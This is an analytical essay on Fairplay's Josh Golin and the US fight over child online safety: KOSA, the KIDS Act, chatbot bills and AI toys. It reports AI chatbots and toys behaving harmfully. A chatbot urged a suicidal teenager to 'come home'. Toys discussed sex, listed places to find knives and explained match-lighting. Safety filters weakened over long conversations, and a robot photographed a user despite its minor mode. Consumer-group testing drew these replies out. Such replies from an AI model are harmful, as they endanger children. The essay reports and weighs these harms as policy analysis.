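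Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned that officials enforcing KOSA could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. He said he was more concerned now because the FTC under President Trump was "viciously targeting trans kids". Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, predicted "a censorship and surveillance nightmare" for young people who rely on online communities.

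Neither bill lists sexuality or gender among its harms. To act against a platform for recommending videos about being transgender, the FTC would have to tie a design feature to a listed harm, such as a diagnosable disorder related to compulsive use. The KIDS Act also forbids enforcement based on the viewpoint of protected speech. Such a case might well fail in court, but a company that wants to avoid the FTC may remove the videos before any case begins. Golin does not address this objection in his statements on the Senate committee's work, nor does Fairplay in its statements on the House vote. They should, because Markey has offered to work with KOSA's sponsors on it.

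The other main objection is about age checks. In *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, LaCasse quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, calling the duty of care a major step towards requiring age verification. Companies might inspect identity documents, scan faces or check bank records, so both adults and children would have to hand over sensitive data to access lawful speech.

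Both versions of KOSA include a provision that age verification is not required, so The Record's statement that a duty of care would require "highly effective" checks goes too far. EFF's argument that the bill would push companies toward age checks is more persuasive, because a company that is liable for what it should have known about a user's age has a good reason to find out. The Congressional Research Service expects that some operators might verify ages and others might change their services for everyone. The second approach would avoid the privacy problem, and most adults could live with autoplay switched off by default, but companies would lose some of the engagement that Golin says they are trying to protect.

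Golin supports the tougher knowledge test, and his complaint about children who lie about their age is a good reason to support it. But the test also increases the pressure for age checks, which he and Fairplay did not address in their statements on the summer's votes.

EFF still opposed the House package after the duty of care was removed. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026) urged the Senate to reject the package, calling it an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. The package explicitly requires age verification for websites where more than a third of the material is sexual material harmful to minors.

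Fight for the Future also complained that Congress was avoiding the business model of large technology companies, a complaint Golin has made for years. He thinks a duty of care would change that model, but Fight for the Future thinks it would mostly produce censorship.

### From hearings to votes

On 31 January 2024 the heads of several technology companies testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee while bereaved families held up pictures of their children. Golin (2024), in *Statement of Fairplay's Josh Golin after today's Senate Judiciary Committee hearing*, complained of "another hearing, more evasions". He named nine committee members he expected to join KOSA's 47 cosponsors, and urged the majority leader to hold a vote immediately. "Pointed questions and sound bites won't save lives, but KOSA will," he said. That promise went beyond the evidence, but his impatience was understandable,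 since he had asked the same committee to legislate a year earlier.

The Senate passed KOSA that year by 91 votes to 3. House leaders, citing free speech concerns, let the bill expire. House Republicans then rewrote it at least three times to satisfy their own members and prepare it for legal challenges, according to The Washington Times (2026), and dropped the duty of care.

OpenAI endorsed KOSA in May 2026, and in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), Golin took the endorsement as a sign of momentum. In June, after Britain and Canada moved to restrict young people's use of social media, he told companies to drop their opposition to KOSA. He said in Fairplay's *Statement* (2026) that if they refused simple steps to make their products safer, they "should lose their right to target children".

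The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes, and the bill passed with 11 more than it needed. KOSA's Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* and promised not to "greenlight hollow reforms".

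In a statement that did not quote Golin, Fairplay (2026) called the vote "a valuable step forward" but "not enough", and said it would keep pushing for a duty of care. Fairplay explained its reasoning further in a second statement, *KIDS Act Statement* (2026). It deferred to ParentsSOS, a network of parents whose children died after online harms, saying that their position "should take precedence" because they knew the consequences of failure and had done the hard work of lobbying.

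Ten of those parents signed the accompanying letter. They praised the bill's default protections, its ban on targeted advertising to minors, the tougher knowledge test and the freedom it left to states, but still asked for a duty of care. One of them, Maurine Molak, lost her 16-year-old son David to suicide after he was cyberbullied. She told The Record that she had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet lawmakers. Fairplay credits the parents with the agreement on preemption, and The Record also calls their part in the negotiations pivotal.

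The parents' experience is a strong reason to hear them, but it can't settle whether a particular clause will work. Fairplay also co-founded ParentsSOS, so it was not quite deferring to an outside group. The better reason for welcoming the bill is that the parents had won real concessions in it. Some House Democrats reasoned similarly. "It's not how I would write the bill. But we're not in the majority," Representative Ted Lieu said in *Kids safety package wins House approval*, from his office.

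Fairplay and the two senators wanted the same final law but disagreed about how much the House had contributed to it. Fairplay's assessment seems fairer, since the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the House version, and platforms would have to pay for an independent audit every year. Senator Marsha Blackburn later called that version "toothless". She has a stronger case about what it leaves out, because a bill that Golin and his allies promote largely by citing teenagers' depression, eating disorders and suicides ought to put some obligation on companies to prevent them.

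The White House and Blackburn had been discussing a deal in which the administration would support KOSA in return for preempting some state AI laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). On 29 July, in Fairplay's *Welcoming Senate Markup of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), Golin said he was pleased that the Senate Commerce Committee would take up KOSA by itself, because children's safety "should never be a bargaining chip". He asked the committee to approve it without amendments.

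The committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, using a revised text from Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was one of the nine senators Golin had singled out in 2024. Golin thanked Cruz in Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026) and said KOSA would be the most important new law protecting children online "in nearly 30 years". He also stressed that both chambers now agreed that states should keep passing and enforcing their own laws.

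As of late August 2026, neither KOSA nor COPPA 2.0 had become law. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had not yet scheduled a floor vote on KOSA, and any bill that does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. COPPA 2.0 looks closer to passing, since each chamber has already approved a version and negotiators can compromise on the remaining differences, such as which ages it covers. A compromise on KOSA's duty of care is harder. Blackburn has said the Senate "cannot and will not" accept a KOSA without it, and House leaders strongly oppose including it. Golin told The Record that the two sides were closer than they had ever been, but admitted that some of their differences might be impossible to resolve.

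## AI chatbots and AI toys

In a statement that Fairplay published on 4 June 2026, Golin criticised a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for ignoring harms that children had already suffered from AI chatbots. He listed suicide, sexual exploitation, and damage to mental health from "compulsive use and unhealthy attachment". He also objected that the draft could limit states' powers and that it encouraged schools to use AI before anyone had proved it safe or effective.

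The concern about compulsive use comes from Golin's case against social media, but the concern about attachment to the product itself is new. A Snapchat streak puts pressure on a friendship between two children, while a companion chatbot, a program designed to converse like a friend or partner, replaces one of them. It is available at any hour, and a child can't lose it to boredom or other friends. A lonely thirteen-year-old who feels loyal to it will come back without a streak counter.

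Companies also have less of an excuse for what their chatbots say. When a stranger sends a girl a sexual message on Instagram, Meta can point out that the stranger wrote it, but a chatbot's sexual message comes from the company's own product. Golin's Instagram figures were weaker because it is hard to separate a product's design from its users' behaviour, but that problem mostly disappears when the child is talking to a chatbot.

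His evidence on suicide consists of individual cases. A California State Assembly document describes Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" seconds earlier. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused Juliana's death. In Setzer's case, the evidence includes what the chatbot said to him, which a survey of screen time can't provide. Such cases can't show how common the harm is, but a company has good reason to prevent replies like the one Setzer received even if they are rare.

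Golin's remark about schools is harder to assess, because "AI in schools" could mean a maths tutor that a teacher supervises or a chatbot that pupils confide in, and a trial of one would provide little evidence about the other. Still, it is reasonable to ask for evidence before the government encourages schools to adopt a product.

### Four safeguards for chatbots

On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and advanced two chatbot bills, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. Golin welcomed both chatbot bills in a Fairplay statement and named four protections they would add.

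The first is strong default settings for long-term memory, which stores details from a user's earlier conversations and feeds them to the chatbot in later ones. If a girl mentions on Monday that her best friend has stopped speaking to her, the chatbot might ask on Tuesday how she is coping. This may comfort her, but it also makes the program seem like someone who cares about her, and it leaves the company with a file of her secrets. Memory could also help a tutoring program keep a record of her trouble with fractions, which is a good reason to regulate the default instead of banning the feature. A protective default would presumably keep memory off until she or a parent turned it on.

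A ban on advertising to minors through chatbots extends Fairplay's oldest cause. Even a teenager could find a chatbot's advertisement hard to recognise if, for example, she told the chatbot one night that she hated her skin and the next day it recommended a face cream in the same sympathetic tone.

The bills would also stop companies from using minors' data to train AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit many examples, which can include users' conversations, and a company can't easily remove one child's influence afterwards. The ban would protect privacy and remove one commercial reason to keep children talking. However, models trained without children's data may interpret what children say less accurately.

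Finally, the bills would prohibit features that cause compulsive use. A regulator could fairly easily ban a daily reward for logging in. But a chatbot's attentive, agreeable manner may do more than any reward to bring a child back, and it is also much of what makes the product pleasant to use. Proving that one feature causes compulsive use will be as hard for chatbots as it is for social media.

None of these four protections directly governs what a chatbot tells a suicidal child, so a company could comply with all of them and still sell one that responds disastrously. Golin also asked for "strong, baseline safety-by-design requirements", perhaps with this problem in mind, but he did not say what they should be.

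States have again moved faster than Congress. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California's governor signed a set of laws in September that, among other things, limit chatbot sessions. Companies are helping to shape such laws, and McQue reports that they have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products. That supports Golin's view that they will not give up much voluntarily.

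### Hello Barbie and the Mattel partnership

An AI toy is a doll, plush animal or toy robot with a built-in chatbot. Typically, the toy records the child and sends the recording over the internet, and software turns the speech into text. The text goes to a language model, often a general-purpose one from a company such as OpenAI, along with the toymaker's instructions, such as to act as a cheerful bear and avoid adult subjects. The model writes a reply, which the toy plays in a synthetic voice.

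Because the model generates its replies on the spot, the toymaker can't check them all in advance. The toy also sends the child's words outside the home. R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, said they probably go to both the toymaker and the AI company, and perhaps to others (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

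In 2015, Golin's group fought Mattel's release of Hello Barbie, a talking doll simpler than today's AI toys, which recorded children and answered with scripted lines. Fairplay says it helped turn the release "into a dud", though this is its own account and the doll may have failed for other reasons.

A decade after Hello Barbie, Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI on 12 June 2025. OpenAI's *Bringing the magic of AI to Mattel's iconic brands* (2025) presented it as a way to reimagine how fans interact with Mattel's brands. Golin replied the next day in Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel's new partnership with OpenAI* (2025). He called Hello Barbie a "creepy surveillance doll" and said that children's creativity thrives when their own imagination powers their play. He saw "no reason to believe" that the companies' guardrails would keep children safe, because AI often makes things up or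 gives harmful advice. He asked Mattel to end the partnership "before it harms more kids".

It was sensible to object before the partnership had released a toy, even though it could hardly have harmed anyone yet, because a company loses less by dropping a plan than by withdrawing a product it already sells. Golin's doubts about guardrails were also reasonable, and later tests confirmed some of them.

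### The advisory and the letters

Rachel Franz, who directs Fairplay's programme for young children, has been the group's main spokesperson on AI toys since then. On 20 November 2025 Fairplay advised families not to buy any, with the support of about 80 organisations and 80 experts, according to Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025). The signatories included Fairplay's founder Susan Linn, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky and Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology.

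Fairplay's advisory *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* gives five reasons the toys are unsafe: they usually run on the same AI that has already harmed older children, exploit young children's trust, disrupt relationships, collect intimate data and displace creative play.

Mattel announced in December that it would delay the first toy from the partnership. In Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025), Franz said Mattel had "heard the concerns" of the coalition and urged the company to make the delay permanent. She gave no evidence that the campaign had caused the delay, though the advisory had named Mattel less than a month earlier.

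Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, KOSA's sponsors, wrote to Mattel and five other toymakers on the day of Franz's statement. They asked eight questions, including whether any features discouraged children from ending a conversation and whether parents could turn off all data collection. On 6 January 2026, Fairplay, PIRG and dozens of other groups wrote to the companies asking them to publish their answers, but did not ask for a ban. A California state senator made a similar request to OpenAI and Mattel later that month (California State Senate, 2026).

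### What the toys have done

PIRG first tested AI toys in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that the toys could have disturbing conversations. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that discussed sex at length and told researchers where to find knives. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily suspended sales.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and two failed badly, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's plastic bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries one for only a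 few minutes could miss the problem.

Other toys had improved. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, protested less when researchers ended a conversation, and its owners could disable the chatbot entirely. These results count against Golin's claim that there was no reason to believe guardrails would work, but they don't show that parents can tell which toys have good guardrails.

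Adults ran these tests, and some tried hard to elicit inappropriate responses. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News coaxed a plush cat into describing historical atrocities in graphic detail. Few four-year-olds would ask about atrocities, but one might well ask where the knives are because she wants to cut up an apple.

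The privacy failures occurred without prompting. The Ropet robotic pet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker said would prevent new photos. *More Tech, Less Play* (Linn and Franz, 2026) reports that researchers found that anyone could access recordings of tens of thousands of children's conversations with Miko.

There is solid evidence that some AI toys produce dangerous replies and violate families' privacy, but less evidence that they have injured children. The advisory describes no child hurt by an AI toy and relies instead on harm from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. The comparison is fair for unpredictable replies, since the underlying models are often the same. It is weaker for suicide, because a toddler with a talking toy rabbit is in a very different situation from a teenager who spends months in a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

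### What the toys might do to development

Fairplay argues more broadly that even a well-behaved AI toy is bad for young children. Its advisory cites a finding that 75 per cent of children aged 3 to 10 believe Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. The finding comes from a 2017 paper on voice assistants, subtitled "Initial Explorations in Child-Agent Interaction". It suggests that children trust talking machines, but it doesn't show that this trust damages their later relationships. Fairplay acknowledges in the advisory that "we do not yet know the repercussions" and infers possible harm from research on child development.

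Linn and Franz write that a child playing with a silent toy bear has to invent its personality and both sides of every conversation, and that she can use it to act out things that frighten her. An AI toy, they argue, supplies half the conversation itself. It also smooths over conflict, whereas two children who want the same ball have to learn to take turns.

Their best example comes from Cambridge University researchers, who watched children aged 3 to 5 play with Gabbo, a plush toy from Curio. When a three-year-old called Joshua told Gabbo that he was sad, it told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject. An attentive adult would have asked him why he was sad. The toy failed as a companion when the child wanted one, though one exchange can't show a lasting effect.

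Linn and Franz expect better models to respond better, and argue that a more convincing toy would be more harmful because children would spend more time with it and less with people. They may be right, but then Gabbo's clumsy responses are not a reason to oppose its successors. Their case would depend on whether AI toys reduce the time children spend with people, which researchers could measure within months by comparing families with and without one.

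Whether an AI toy benefits a child probably depends on what it replaces. While a father cooks dinner, a toy that asks his daughter questions may be an improvement if she would otherwise watch cartoons, but it is a loss if she would otherwise help him cook. According to the advisory, a child might learn a few facts or words from an AI toy, but this is much less valuable than creative play. Blackburn and Blumenthal were more hopeful about AI in general, writing that it had "incredible potential" to help children with learning and accessibility.

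### Advice, safeguards or a ban

For a family choosing a present, the advice to buy no AI toys is sound. A plain teddy bear is cheaper and records nobody, and AI toys have few proven benefits for a child to miss. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using the rule of thumb that a good toy is 90 per cent child and 10 per cent toy. A law that stops every family from buying AI toys needs a stronger justification than this advice does.

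The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes blanket bans on chatbots for children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying ineffective approaches from social media regulation, including bans and age verification. She wants transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws that still fails to protect children.

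This argument works well for general chatbots, which a 15-year-old may use to understand chemistry homework. Golin's position on chatbots is close to it, since the four protections he praised in August are safeguards rather than bans. The argument is less convincing for small children's toys. Parental controls help only if they work, and Ropet's Minor Mode did not. Franz also said in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here".

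The case for a ban depends heavily on children's age. Linn and Franz asked people to refuse AI toys for "young children", and most of their developmental evidence concerns preschoolers, who are more trusting than teenagers and worse at telling fantasy from reality. California's *SB 867* also covers much older children. The law, which the governor signed in September, imposes a four-year moratorium on making or selling toys with companion chatbots, starting on 1 January 2027. It defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. New York's governor signed a five-year moratorium on 24 November, which takes effect in February and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. New York's limit fits the evidence better, though it still extends well beyond preschool.

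California's definition also means the law bans a chatbot inside a plush rabbit but not the same chatbot on a tablet. This distinction makes some sense, because a child may cuddle and trust a rabbit in a way she wouldn't a tablet. But the law will do little for a six-year-old who talks to the chatbot on her mother's phone. The California Legislature's analysis lists the state's retailers' association among the bill's opponents. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban chatbots in children's toys nationwide.

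### Amazon

On 23 November 2026, Fairplay and more than 150 other groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. They also asked the companies to refund families who had already bought one. According to Fairplay's *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (2026), the coalition had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings advertised a toy for children aged three and up but gave its age range elsewhere as 16 to 18.

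The coalition appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a company should show that a product is safe before selling it. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, as in the Baby Einstein case, rather than on critics, as with social media. Precaution is easier to defend for toys than for most technology because children lose so little by waiting.

By 2 December Amazon had removed most AI toys for children and said brands would need its approval before selling them. It also told KQED that it would not sell them in California once the ban began (*Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Franz said the removals showed "that AI toys are dangerous for kids". They show only that Amazon no longer wanted to sell the toys, and the new state laws gave it a reason to stop besides the letter. Still, Amazon gave a noncommittal answer on the day of the letter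 and acted within ten days, so the campaign and PIRG's tests probably contributed to the decision.

The removals included Miko's toys as well as Alilo's. Miko told Giella that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails in its report. Good guardrails would be a reason to treat Miko differently from Alilo if the problem is bad replies, but they do not solve the problem if it is a child's friendship with a machine. Fairplay's coalition has not settled which of these is the problem. Its letter implies that a toy could return to sale after passing a test, whereas Turkle said in 2025 that nothing would make chatbot products safe for children.

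The test would also be difficult to run. The coalition wants it to cover psychological and developmental harm, but Cross has said that nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first children raised with AI companions grow up. Short studies could show much sooner whether the toys reduce children's conversation and play with other people. California's moratorium expires on 1 January 2031, so researchers have about four years to run such studies.
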